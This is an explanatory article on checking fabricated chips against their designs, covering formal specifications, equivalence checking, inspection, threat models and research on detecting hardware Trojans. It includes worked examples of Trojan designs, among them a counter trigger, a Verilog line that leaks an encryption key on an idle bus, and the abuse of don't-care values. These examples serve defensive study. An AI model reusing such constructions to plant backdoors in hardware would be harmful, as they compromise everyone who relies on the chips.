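# Checking a manufactured chip against its design with formal specification and AI tools

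## How a design becomes a chip, and what has to be checked

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrical switches) and the metal wires joining them. The largest chips hold hundreds of billions of transistors. Most companies that design chips draw them on a computer and send the drawing to a foundry, a factory that builds chips for other firms. They do this mostly because of cost. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single design firm could not feasibly copy a foundry's equipment and know-how. The finished chip comes back in a sealed package with metal contacts. Its owner usually cannot tell whether the foundry built exactly what the designers drew, or whether somebody altered the chip on the way.

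Checking a manufactured chip against its design combines verification and inspection, which engineers mostly keep separate. In verification, they use mathematics and simulation to compare descriptions of a circuit, all of which are computer files. In inspection, they photograph or measure the physical chip. A small example circuit shows how the two fit together.

### From a sentence to silicon

A simple circuit has four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either on (1) or off (0), and one output, F. F is off whenever A and B are both on, or C and D are both on, and it is on otherwise. In symbols, F = not((A and B) or (C and D)).

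That sentence is a **specification**, a statement of what the circuit must do and, ideally, must not do. It defines F completely: of the sixteen combinations of inputs, F is on for nine and off for seven. CCC and SRC's *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, the report of a workshop that two American research consortia held in 2013, describes real specifications as plain-language documents that run to hundreds or thousands of pages, with gaps and contradictions that later cause faults. A *formal* specification is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, which removes the ambiguity, but its writers can still specify the wrong behavior.

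Designers then write the function as source code. In Verilog, a common language for describing hardware, F takes one line, which Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a cryptocurrency research group, happens to use as its own example:

`assign F = ~((A & B) | (C & D));`

The tilde means "not", the ampersand means "and", and the bar means "or". Engineers call code at this level **RTL**, for register-transfer level. A register is a tiny memory that holds a value until the next tick of the chip's clock, and RTL describes how data moves between registers at each tick. F has no memory of its own. In a working chip, it would sit between registers that supply A to D at one tick and registers that store its output at the next.

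A synthesis program turns the RTL into a **netlist**, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Translated literally, F is two AND gates feeding an OR gate, followed by an inverter, but the program can only use what the foundry can build. Every foundry supplies a process design kit (PDK), which includes a library of **standard cells**, ready-made drawings of small logic functions that a design can reuse. The SkyWater PDK, an openly published kit for an old 130-nanometre process, has a cell called a22oi that computes exactly this function. The netlist for F can therefore be a single a22oi with its inputs wired to A, B, C and D.

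That cell contains eight transistors, according to the transistor listing in the SkyWater PDK (2020). Four are n-type, which conduct when their input is on, and four are p-type, which conduct when it is off. The n-type transistors for A and B are connected in series between the output and ground, so the output drops to 0 when both conduct. The n-type transistors for C and D form a second path of the same kind. The p-type transistors connect the output to the power supply only when at least one of A and B is off and at least one of C and D is off. For each of the sixteen input combinations, exactly one of the n-type and p-type networks conducts.

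Placement and routing software next decides where each cell goes and draws the wires. The result is the **layout**, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a file format called GDSII. A specialist firm typically uses the layout to make the masks, stencils that each carry the pattern of one layer. The foundry shines light through the masks to print the patterns onto a silicon wafer, building up a dozen or more layers of metal joined by vertical metal connections called **vias**. The wafer is then cut into chips, which are packaged and tested. On the finished chip, F is a patch of silicon a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

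### Six claims in a row

The claim that a chip does what its design specifies is a chain of six claims, any of which can fail while the other five hold.

| Claim | The two sides | How one settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification matches what people wanted | An intention and a document | Judgement: review, worked examples |
| The RTL meets the specification | Two files | Mathematics, if the specification is formal |
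| The netlist equals the RTL | Two files | Mathematics: equivalence checking |
| The layout equals the netlist | Two files | Mathematics: layout-versus-schematic checking |
| The silicon equals the layout | An object and a file | Measurement |
| This chip equals the one that inspectors examined | Two objects | Measurement and sampling |

When both sides of a check are files, a computer has everything it needs to give an exact answer. Equivalence checking either proves that two descriptions of a circuit always give the same outputs or finds an input on which they differ. For F the proof is trivial, since the line of Verilog and the a22oi cell agree on all sixteen rows of the truth table. Industrial designs require sophisticated software, but *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists both RTL-to-netlist equivalence checking and layout-versus-schematic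 checking as ordinary parts of the design flow. It also cites estimates that verification as a whole takes 60 to 70 percent of a chip's development cost and schedule.

Formal proof cannot establish that a physical chip matches its design. Flashbots separates two statements that an outside verifier would have to vouch for. The first is that placing and routing the netlist with the foundry's kit yields the layout file, which anyone with the files and tools can recompute. The second is that an image of the chip matches the layout. Checking this depends on a microscope, the person who prepared the sample, and a rule for how much mismatch to tolerate. The check has error rates for both false negatives (altered parts that pass as genuine) and false positives (genuine parts that raise an alarm).

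A chip can differ from its layout even when the foundry is honest. CCC and SRC note that manufacturers may adjust a layout to make it easier to produce, generally in consultation with the designers but possibly without their knowledge. A mismatch between silicon and layout is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not in itself evidence of an attack.

The last claim in the table matters because the realistic high-resolution inspection methods usually destroy the chip. As Dorschel and colleagues describe them, these methods grind or etch the chip away and photograph what appears underneath. Nobody has looked inside the chip that goes into service, so trust in it has to come from sampling or from a non-destructive test that links it to the chip that was destroyed.

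### Defects, bugs and Trojans

A chip can compute the wrong thing for three quite different reasons, and F can illustrate them all.

A **defect** is an accidental manufacturing flaw. If a defect holds input D at 0 in one chip, that chip computes not(A and B) and gives the wrong answer for three of the sixteen input combinations, while the chip next to it on the wafer works correctly. Manufacturers test chips to find and discard the defective ones.

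A **bug** is an unintentional mistake in the design. If the designer typed an ampersand where the bar belongs, F is wrong for six of the sixteen combinations in every chip the foundry makes. Photographing the chips would not reveal the bug, because they match the layout, which contains the same mistake.

A **hardware Trojan** is a deliberate, hidden change. Suppose someone adds a counter and a small selector switch to the circuit for F. The output is F until the counter runs out, and the opposite of F afterwards. All sixteen answers are right on the test bench because the counter is still running.

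The counter is the Trojan's *trigger*, the condition that activates it, and the flipped output is its *payload*, the harm it does. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes the general structure of a Trojan as a good circuit and a malicious one side by side, with a selector that passes the malicious output through once the trigger fires. A trigger can fire after a certain length of time, on a particular data value, or on a sequence of values over several clock ticks. A payload can emit something extra, such as a secret key, or corrupt data in transit. Emitting something extra is easier for the attacker, because corrupted data tends to break other things and draw attention. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which presents a tool for finding Trojans in RTL, sorts their effects into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded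 performance.

None of this takes up much of a chip. By Flashbots' count, a trigger that compares a 64-bit value with a constant takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors. On a chip with a hundred billion transistors, 400 is about four in every billion.

A Trojan differs from a bug in intent, which can't be seen in the circuit. Developers routinely build hidden access into a design for debugging, as an article in Semiconductor Engineering observes, and if nobody removes it before release, an attacker can use it just as well as a planted backdoor. An inspector can report that a circuit contains something the reference lacks, but finding out why it is there requires a separate investigation.

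### Who could insert one, and which claim it would break

*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* estimates that thousands of engineers may have access to a chip during its creation. Which check is needed depends on the stage at which someone alters the chip, because a change at each stage makes a different claim false.

At the RTL stage, a Trojan could be inserted by the chip company's own designers or by outside vendors who sell ready-made design blocks. A modern chip can contain tens or hundreds of these blocks. The Trojan is then carried into the netlist, the layout and the silicon with the rest of the design, so later comparisons find no mismatch, even if the physical inspection is flawless. Only the claim that the RTL meets the specification is false, and complicit members of the validation team can help hide that.

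Malicious design software could add a Trojan while producing the netlist or the layout. In principle, this is the easiest case to catch, because the software's input and output are still files that a second, independent tool can compare.

After the designers send off the layout, it can be tampered with during file transfer, at the mask shop or at the foundry. Dorschel and colleagues consider an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. The attacker could be an outsider who has broken into the foundry's file storage, or an employee with access to intermediate files. Neither needs accomplices in the factory, because the normal production line would build the altered layout. The Trojan would then be in the chip but not in any file the designers hold. The researchers think no practical defence exists against a foundry that is malicious as a whole and free to change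 anything. Later, someone handling packaging or shipping could substitute a different chip.

CCC and SRC judged in 2013 that bugs were a likelier source of trouble than Trojans, and that inserting a Trojan was harder and less likely during fabrication than during design. They reasoned partly that electronic access to design files is easier to get than physical access to a production line. The cell-swapping attack weakens that argument somewhat, because it happens at the foundry but only requires editing a file. However, that attack is a researchers' scenario. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, who ran a detection experiment on four real chips, trace public discussion of hardware Trojans to the US Department of Defense in 2005, and *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* cites only unconfirmed reports of compromised hardware. Attackers may now need less skill. A study led by Jason Blocklove,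 a doctoral student at New York University, found that AI systems like ChatGPT can create hardware Trojans, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Caution* (2026).

### Why ordinary verification misses the extra circuit

Verification would often miss a Trojan in the RTL despite the large sums spent on it, according to CCC and SRC. The industry's process concentrates on checking that the chip does what it was designed to do, and largely neglects checking whether it does anything else.

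Part of the reason is that specifications describe what the chip should do and leave the rest open, sometimes on purpose, to avoid restricting the designers too early. If a specification doesn't say that the chip must not do something, engineers have no written rule to check that behavior against.

Sixteen tests cover F completely only because F has no memory. With the hidden counter added, the same sixteen tests pass at first and fail later. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* gives the example of a 40-bit counter in a chip running at a billion ticks a second. The counter fires after about 1.1 trillion ticks, or roughly twenty minutes of use. A validation test before manufacture might run for 10 million ticks, less than a hundred-thousandth of that number. A trigger set off by a specific data value is even harder to find by testing. Trying every 64-bit value at a billion per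 second would take some 585 years, and an attacker can choose a 128-bit value instead.

Formal methods can cover every state a design can reach, rather than a sample, but only for the properties someone has thought to state. At the 2015 Design Automation Conference, organisers challenged engineers to plant bugs that a high-quality set of formal checks would miss. This turned out to be relatively easy with malicious changes. The account in Semiconductor Engineering promotes OneSpin, which sells tools for catching what such checks miss and so has an interest in the Problem looking large. The bluntest verdict, though, comes from a paper on the exercise by I. Tripathi and colleagues, who wrote of designing a change to slip past the checks, "we believe that this can always be done."

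Some claims in the chain are that a design meets a description, and others are that it equals one. RTL can meet its specification and still do extra things in cases the specification doesn't cover, but a netlist that equals its RTL cannot add any behavior that reaches an output. If the netlist contained an added counter that would one day flip F, an equivalence checker would produce the sequence of inputs that exposes it. The comparison covers only logical outputs, so it misses information that leaks through heat or power draw. The question about "anything else" can therefore be answered well in the middle of the chain, but poorly at the top, where the answer depends on what people wrote into the reference. At the bottom, factory tests look for defects and not for Trojans, so somebody has to examine the silicon itself.

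AI developers have a direct stake in whether chips can be trusted, since a model can be no more trustworthy than the hardware that runs it. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports research in which hacked hardware led chatbots to give faulty and dangerous answers, though such hacking need not involve a foundry. Governments worry about dependence because advanced chips now matter to national security, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) argues that the chips' complexity and concentrated supply chain make them hard to verify. In September the US standards agency, NIST (2026), recommended verifiable components, formal methods and AI-assisted analysis for hardware security.

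## Choosing the claim to test and the reference to test against

Checking every claim in the chain takes money and requires files that the chip's owner may not have. Before running any tool, the owner has to decide whom to suspect and what to compare the chip with. Security engineers call the first decision a **threat model**, a statement of who might attack and what they could reach.

### Whom to suspect

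Each suspect could falsify only some of the six claims.

| Suspect | What to check | What the owner may assume |
|---|---|---|
| The chip company's designers | The RTL meets the specification; also the netlist and layout, if the same people produce them | The silicon equals the layout, and this chip equals the inspected one |
| A supplier of bought-in blocks | The block meets its own specification, in whatever form it arrived | The rest of the design, and everything after the layout |
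| The design software | The netlist equals the RTL and the layout equals the netlist, using another vendor's tool | The RTL meets the specification, and the silicon equals the layout |
| The foundry | The silicon equals the layout, and this chip equals the inspected one | All the file-to-file claims, if the cell library is sound |
| Someone who handled the chip later | This chip equals the inspected one | Everything earlier |

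The right-hand column concerns malice only. An owner who trusts the designers still has to look for their bugs.

No row covers the claim that the specification matches what people wanted. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German cybersecurity agency, assumes that it does. The study then scores each attack for effort and impact. Effort depends on how much reverse engineering the attacker needs, from 1 for source code to 5 for a finished device, and halves if the attacker works somewhere the owner doesn't control. Impact doubles there, and doubles again if the attacker can edit the design directly. An outside design house that alters the RTL gets the lowest effort (0.5) and the highest impact (4). A foundry employee who alters the layout gets 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact, and somebody who swaps finished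 chips gets 2.5 and 2. These scores are judgements, since there are no confirmed attacks to fit them to, but their order agrees with the view of CCC and SRC that design is easier to attack than fabrication.

Purchased blocks can arrive as RTL, a netlist or a finished layout, and each later form is harder for the buyer to read. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) considers a buyer who has only a netlist from an untrusted vendor and no trusted version to compare it with. The tool can then only rank the gates by how unusual their surroundings are, so that an engineer looks at the most unusual ones first.

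Papers differ on whom they distrust at the foundry. Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, trust the foundry's owner, who has legal and financial obligations to customers, but not every employee. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that alters only part of a batch. Its example is a run of at least 100 smart cards for bank logins, a few of which the foundry makes with a separate mask. Cutting open a handful of cards would probably miss the altered ones. Even an honest foundry replaces its masks as they wear out, according to *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from NDIA, an American defence industry association. A later lot may therefore come from different masks than the chip that inspectors took apart, so a claim about silicon should name the lot it covers.

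The foundry usually supplies the cell library as well, so the reference itself can be compromised. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) automates an attack in which the supplier alters the inside of some standard cells before synthesis. The netlist looks unchanged because it still lists the same cells. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) turned two existing libraries, one of them for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, into malicious ones. The design house receives cells whose Trojans are inactive, and the foundry swaps in active versions during fabrication. An owner who suspects the foundry should therefore check that each cell's drawing computes the function its name indicates, as the eight transistors of a22oi do, before trusting any layout built from the library.

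### What to compare the chip with

The easiest reference to obtain is another chip from the same batch. Comparing the two requires no secret files, and it can expose a substituted chip or one made with a different mask, cases where dissecting a few samples fails. But chips made from the same masks share whatever the masks contain, so if the foundry had added the hidden counter to every copy of F, comparing copies would not reveal it.

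A chip known to be good, called a *golden* chip, would get around this, but someone first has to establish that it is good, and close inspection destroys it. The owner is left with images, or with measurements of power and timing taken before the dissection. Having a trusted foundry make the golden chip doesn't help with the measurements because, according to *LASCA* (2020), processes differ so much that a golden chip from one foundry can't be used to judge a chip from another. The golden chip normally has to come from the foundry under suspicion.

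The layout is the most direct reference for checking the foundry's work. An added gate or a rerouted wire appears in photographs of the chip as a shape that isn't in the layout. Comparing the chip with the layout can't expose a Trojan that was already in the RTL.

The foundry routinely adjusts the layout, so the owner also has to choose which version to use as the reference. NDIA mentions corrections that compensate for the way light blurs small shapes, and extra metal that keeps each layer flat. If the owner compares the chip with the layout as sent to the foundry, they will have to sort through many harmless differences, but the foundry's edited version may already contain the Trojan.

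A netlist records a circuit's connections but not its geometry, so inspectors have to recover the circuit from images of the chip and compare its logic with the netlist's. This comparison is unaffected by the foundry's harmless edits to the geometry, but it also misses harmful changes that leave the connections intact, such as a wire thinned to fail early.

RTL is the version that people can read and audit, and the one most likely to be public, but it doesn't describe the whole chip. diyhpl.us' *Pitfalls and approaches to open-source security on semiconductors* describes tools that insert self-test circuits for memory at a later stage, and partly manual tweaks to the layout after that. An inspector who has only the RTL will find logic that the source code doesn't explain, and must decide whether it is test circuitry or a Trojan that resembles it.

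If the owner has only a specification, they can test the chip's behavior or try to prove stated properties of a recovered circuit. The specification is the only reference that could expose a Trojan the designers inserted, because every other file on the list may contain the same Trojan. It cannot expose behavior that its writers did not think to forbid.

An owner who suspects both the designers and the foundry needs the specification, the layout, and file-to-file checks that connect them. *Integrity at Every Link* (Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers) recommends developing a chain of equivalence checks from the specification to the finished device, but found no established formal process for it.

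### Why the files are secret

Outsiders rarely get a layout, and the chip company may not be allowed to share one. A process design kit reveals how the foundry's process works, so foundries normally release it only under non-disclosure agreements. Flashbots explains that these agreements also cover layouts made with the kit, so even a company that designed every circuit itself can't publish its layout. Many chips also contain licensed parts, such as memory controllers, whose owners forbid publishing even the RTL.

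Certification also gives manufacturers a good commercial reason to keep their designs closed, because large customers such as banks and governments want certified chips. Laboratories evaluate most secure chips under a standard called Common Criteria, whose higher levels require developers to have controls that keep the design confidential. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, a post by the hardware designer Bunnie Huang, adds that publishing source code can lower a chip's score, because evaluators judge the chip's flaws easier to find.

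### What is open in 2026

The most prominent open design is OpenTitan, a *root of trust*, the small piece of security hardware that checks a computer's software as it starts. Google launched it in 2018 with the non-profit company lowRISC. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were shipping in Chromebooks, and that Google expected to deploy them in its data centres later that year. Engineers can also reuse blocks from the OpenTitan design, some of which are going into Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips.

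Anyone can read OpenTitan's source code and review its tests, more than 40,000 of which run every night. But Flashbots counts it among the partly open projects, which keep the layout closed so that they can use better manufacturing processes. Outsiders therefore have a reference for the design but not for the silicon. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, concerns the chip's security vulnerabilities, but a chip could resist every attack in the laboratory and still differ from the published RTL.

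A reference that is public down to the layout requires an open process kit. SkyWater's 130-nanometre kit was the first, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*, and GlobalFoundries (180 nanometres) and the German institute IHP (130 nanometres) followed. A comparison by IHP (2025) also includes a 55-nanometre kit with 745 standard cells, but only in abstracted views. These typically show a cell's outline and connection points but not its internal geometry, so they would not be enough to check a photograph of the cell.

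The most advanced processes are at around 2 nanometres. Flashbots estimates that even going from 130 to 28 nanometres can change cost by a factor of 20 and power or speed by a factor of five to ten. A designer can publish every file for a simple controller today, but the open kits are far from supporting a competitive AI chip.

### Committing to a file in advance

A chip company can keep its layout file secret and still use it as a reference later if it publishes a cryptographic hash of the file on the day it sends the layout to the foundry. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, computed from a file of any size. Moving one rectangle in the layout changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a dispute arises years later, the company can give the file to an agreed inspector, who recomputes the hash and confirms that the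 file is the one from that day. A matching hash doesn't show that the file was free of Trojans or that the foundry used it.

*Layout Database File Control* (Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault, 2018) points out that teams often work on the same layout in different file formats. Identical shapes then produce different hashes unless everyone agrees to hash the shapes in a standard order instead of the raw file.

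The foundry's own edits to the layout would also break the match. Bloom and colleagues propose putting a security module in the foundry's editing workstation. The module hashes the incoming layout, adds each edit to a running hash along with who made it, where and when, and signs the result. The chip company receives the edits, recomputes the hash and can examine every change. The foundry then prints the final hash on the chip, either as a pattern in an unused area or in a register readable through one of the chip's pins. This would largely settle which of the two layouts to use, since the chip company would have the edited version and a record of how it changed. But the scheme is meant to guard against a rogue employee who can't tamper with the workstation's hardware. A malicious foundry could still print the expected hash on a chip that doesn't match the layout.

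A commitment can do more when a block is bought from an outside vendor. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) describes how a vendor can commit to a secret netlist and then prove to the buyer that it computes exactly what a public specification requires. The buyer learns roughly how many gates the netlist has, and little else about it. The vendor opens the commitment after the sale, so it can't deliver a different netlist from the one it proved correct.

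The method is slow. The proof for one small substitution table in the AES cipher took 83 minutes, or 29 with an optimisation that reveals slightly more about the proof. For circuits that multiply two numbers, the proof took 53 seconds with 4-bit numbers, seven minutes with 5-bit numbers and 69 minutes with 6-bit numbers. The method also covers only circuits without memory, and almost every block that a chip company buys has some.

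### A buyer with the RTL and no layout

A buyer may trust an open RTL but not the foundry, and be unable to get the layout. Buyers of the Baochip-1x, a security chip that Huang helped design, are in roughly this position. TSMC makes the chip on a 22-nanometre process. The RTL is public for everything on the chip that computes on data, but the bus framework, the USB interface's physical circuitry and analog parts such as voltage regulators are closed. Huang likens the closed parts to wires, because whatever goes in at one end should come out at the other. Users can test this for a broad range of cases, but Huang concedes that testing can't rule out a backdoor.

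A buyer who can't show that the silicon equals the layout can still check a good deal about the chip's memory. The RTL source code gives the number and size of the memory blocks. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a suitable microscope can photograph the blocks through the back of a finished chip without damaging it. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) applies this method to a data cache that the RTL describes as 1,024 words of 32 bits. The image shows 16 column circuits on each side of a central spine, and the total of 32 matches the number of bits in each word.

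An attacker could store malicious code in a hidden memory block and unlock it with a secret sequence of commands that no software scan would find. Even a home-built infrared setup would reveal such a block. An extra row inside an existing block is harder to spot, because the individual bits are too small to see. Huang thinks a row added by someone able to customise memory at the foundry would "probably" be detectable at 22 nanometres, but he can't rule out that it would go undetected. He estimates that an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory without inspection, but at most a few dozen bytes with it.

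Logic is harder to bound. Huang has proposed calculating how many transistors each region of the chip should hold, so that a large Trojan would show up as excess density. Flashbots notes that the necessary proof techniques don't exist yet. Recovering the circuit from a dissected sample would reveal more, and doesn't strictly require the layout.

The buyer could also ask the foundry to show the layout and process kit to a committee of a few verifiers, who would publish only their verdict. Flashbots considers one honest member enough, but the foundry would pick the members, and it is the party under suspicion. Cryptographic proofs could replace trust in the committee, though they would take a lot of computation. Even then, the foundry may not want anyone to image its chips.

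Without such help, the buyer can claim that the inspected chip has the memory blocks its published RTL calls for and no others, though perhaps a few dozen bytes could still be hidden. The claim doesn't cover small changes in the logic or the closed parts. It is still useful, because if a computer wipes all its known memory at startup, foreign code has very little space left to survive in.

A buyer who needs more could choose an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user loads after manufacture, so the foundry can't know in advance where on it the sensitive circuits will be. Huang's earlier device, Precursor, uses an FPGA. Precursor costs about $600, according to Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0*, while a Baochip board sells for about $9.

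## Writing the specification and using AI to draft it

A specification can expose a Trojan that the designers themselves put in, but only if it is precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers write formal specifications in two main forms. One is a list of **assertions**, each stating a single property that the design must always have. The other is a **reference model**, a simpler description of the design's entire behavior that a computer can run and compare with the design.

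For a processor, a reference model defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. For a memory chip, it defines which commands are legal, in what order and how far apart in time. *Autoformalizing Memory Device Specifications with Agents* (Ernst, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) presents models for 13 standards covering DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Each model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in "places" (states such as "a row is open") and commands move tokens between them. The links between places and commands determine which commands can come next and how long the memory controller must wait before sending them. The model therefore defines whether any sequence of commands is legal, and engineers can derive both assertions and test inputs from it.

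Writing these models by hand took hours to days per standard. The standards also keep growing, from 128 pages for DDR2 in 2003 to 496 for DDR5 in 2020. A reference model is complete only for what it describes. The DRAM models cover commands but not the data on the wires, and they omit some delays, such as the one between a read command and the arrival of the data.

Assertions are easier to start with because engineers can add them one at a time. About 80 percent of projects that use assertions have adopted the SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA) language, according to Zheng and colleagues.

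### An arbiter and its assertions

Suppose that two units on a chip, A and B, share a data bus, a bundle of 32 wires. A circuit called an arbiter decides whose turn it is. Unit A asks for the bus by raising the signal `req_a`, and the arbiter lets A have it by raising `gnt_a` (for "grant"). While A holds the bus, the arbiter connects A's data, `data_a`, to the wires. Unit B has the same three signals. The designers want three things:

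1. The two units never hold the bus at the same time.
2. A unit that requests the bus gets it within four clock ticks.
3. While a unit holds the bus, the bus carries that unit's data.

In SVA, with the second and third requirements written for unit A, this becomes:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(gnt_a && gnt_b));
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req_a |-> ##[1:4] gnt_a);
assert property (@(posedge clk) gnt_a |-> bus == data_a);
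```

`assert property` marks a statement that must always hold, and `@(posedge clk)` means the tool checks it at every tick, when the clock signal rises. In the first line, `!` means "not" and `&&` means "and", so A and B must never both have the grant.

The arrow `|->` in the second line means "if the left side is true, the right side must hold". The symbol `##[1:4]` means "between one and four ticks later". The phrase `disable iff (rst)` suspends the check while the chip is resetting. In the third line, `==` means "equals", and the arrow has no delay after it, so the bus must carry A's data in the same tick that A holds the grant. SVA has a second arrow, `|=>`, which moves the check one tick later. With that arrow, a correct arbiter could fail the third assertion each time A gave up the bus.

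Unit B needs its own copies of the last two lines, which makes five assertions. The English left open whether A still gets the bus if it raises its request for one tick and then withdraws it, but writing the assertions forces a decision. Under the second assertion, A must still get the bus, which may not be what the designers meant.

A program called a prover, described in the next section, can then determine whether the arbiter obeys all five assertions for every possible sequence of requests.

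### What happens on the idle bus

None of the five assertions restricts the bus when neither unit holds it. An honest designer might leave the last value on the wires or set them all to zero. A dishonest one could write this:

`assign bus = gnt_a ? data_a : gnt_b ? data_b : secret_key;`

The question marks and colons form a chain of choices. If A has the grant, the bus carries A's data. Otherwise, if B has it, the bus carries B's data. If neither has it, the bus carries an encryption key. The prover would confirm that this arbiter satisfies all five assertions, but any unit that listens to the bus can read the key whenever the bus is idle.

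The counter Trojan in the circuit for F avoided detection by staying inactive until it was triggered. This one needs no trigger because it never breaks a rule. It may be active for much of the time the chip is running, so detection methods that look for rarely used circuitry are likely to miss it.

Fern's doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Barbara, *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security* (2016), studies Trojans of this type in depth. In one demonstration, she altered the on-chip bus of a small Linux system with several user accounts so that the bus passed on data during idle moments. An ordinary user could then read data that the administrator had moved between protected memory addresses. The Trojan added about 1 percent to the system's programmable logic. In another design, a Trojan of the same kind passed the bus component supplier's compliance tests.

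A sixth assertion could fix this by requiring the bus to be zero when neither unit holds it, but the arbiter would then need extra circuitry to force every wire to zero. On AXI4, a common on-chip bus whose data and address lines are typically 32 or 64 bits wide, that means switches on hundreds of wires. Fern suggests forcing only the control signals to zero, since an attacker needs them to mark which idle values carry a message. Alternatively, the specification can require a signal to keep its last valid value until the next valid transfer. This uses less chip area but makes the assertions harder to write.

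### Values that the designer left open

The same gap can appear in the RTL. Verilog lets a designer write `x` for a value that doesn't matter, called a **don't-care**, and the synthesis program picks whichever value gives the smaller circuit. An equivalence checker has to accept any netlist that matches one of the permitted choices. So a netlist that passes the check is guaranteed to add no visible behavior only if the RTL has no don't-cares. An attacker who edits the netlist can connect a don't-care to a secret, and the checker will still accept the result.

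Fern demonstrated this on an elliptic-curve processor, a circuit for public-key cryptography. Some of its control signals were don't-cares during one step of the calculation. Her Trojan used that step to put key bits on an output, while the final answer stayed correct. To find don't-care bits that could be exploited, she set each one to 0 in one copy of the circuit and 1 in another, then ran an equivalence checker on the two copies. If the outputs could differ, an attacker might be able to use the bit. Of the 538 don't-care bits, 35 were definitely dangerous, 272 possibly dangerous and 231 harmless.

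Replacing every don't-care in the processor's main module with a fixed value made the module 8 percent larger. Replacing only the dangerous and possibly dangerous ones made it 1.8 percent larger, and replacing only the definitely dangerous ones made it 0.04 percent larger. So for this type of gap, at least, closing the openings that matter adds little to the module's size once somebody has found them.

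Comparing outputs in this way doesn't reveal which states a circuit can get into. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) addresses that problem. One of its test circuits, which compresses audio, keeps its current state in a three-bit register that can hold eight values, but the circuit uses only six. The designer specified that the two unused values lead back to the starting state, so an attacker who forces the register into one of them, for example by physical interference, can reach the starting state by a route that normal inputs don't provide.

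Dai and Yavuz's tool first works out which states normal inputs can reach. It then looks for transitions that enter those states from unreachable ones, and finally checks whether the circuit behaves differently after such a transition. It searches the netlist because the synthesis program can introduce transitions of this kind that were not in the RTL. The tool needs no trusted copy of the design, and it raised no false alarms on the benchmark circuits.

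### Finding a Trojan that breaks no rule

Fern found a test for Trojans on an idle bus that doesn't require anyone to decide what the bus should carry when idle. It relies on the idea that changing a value that doesn't matter should have no effect on anything that does.

Let x be a signal and C a condition under which the specification leaves x open. In the arbiter, x is the bus and C is "neither unit has the grant". Let f(x) stand for the design's outputs and stored values, as a function of x. Fern's test asks whether the following formula can ever be true:

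C ∧ ( f(x₀) ⊕ f(x₁) )

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊕ means "differs from". The formula is true if condition C holds and two different values of x, x₀ and x₁, lead to different results. A program called a solver searches for inputs that make the formula true. If it finds any, a Trojan or a bug is making part of the design respond to a value it should ignore.

In the arbiter example, the test would flag a unit that stored the idle value or passed it on, but it would not flag the presence of the key on the wires. It would therefore miss an attack in which someone read the wires directly, without needing such a unit.

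Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, tried the method on two small designs, each with and without a Trojan. The first was an adder with about 840 logic gates. Its Trojan saved four bits from the idle bus in an unused part of a register, where an attacker's software could read them later. The second was a UART, a serial port controller, with about 5,800 gates. Its Trojan let other units on the bus write to the UART's registers and so send data off the chip. The solver flagged both Trojans and raised no alarm on the clean versions. It took less than a second for the adder and less than nine seconds for the UART.

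These designs are tiny next to a modern chip, and the tool that translated the Verilog into formulas could only handle designs of limited size. Commercial equivalence checkers can handle much bigger designs, but the one the researchers used could not analyse the UART, because it examines one clock tick at a time and the UART stores bus values before using them.

Someone also has to list the pairs of signals and conditions. An engineer can compile this list for a standard bus from the protocol document. For anything else, the list depends on what people think of, and Fern and colleagues describe the work of identifying these pairs as "still far from complete".

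### Measuring how much the assertions cover

A verification team can partly measure the gaps in a set of assertions. The available measures perform differently, as the arbiter with the leak shows.

Cone-of-influence coverage counts circuitry as covered if it can affect any signal in an assertion. The third assertion mentions the bus, and the key can affect the bus, so the register that holds the key would count as covered. The score would look excellent even though no assertion restricts where the key goes.

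Proof coverage is stricter because it counts only the circuitry needed for the proof. A proof that the bus carries A's data while A has the grant doesn't depend on what happens when nobody has the grant, so the idle branch should show up as uncovered.

In **mutation testing**, engineers introduce small faults into the design one at a time and check whether any assertion or test fails. Replacing the key in the idle branch with any other value causes none of the five assertions to fail, which shows that nothing checks the idle bus.

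Fern applied mutation testing to the UART, which came with a commercial suite of 80 tests. She injected 1,183 faults, and 110 of them passed every test. She set aside 78 of these because they affected neither the signals an attacker could observe nor any function the team was tracking, which left 32 for a person to review. She ranked those 32 by how many observable bits changed, for how long, and in how many of the tests.

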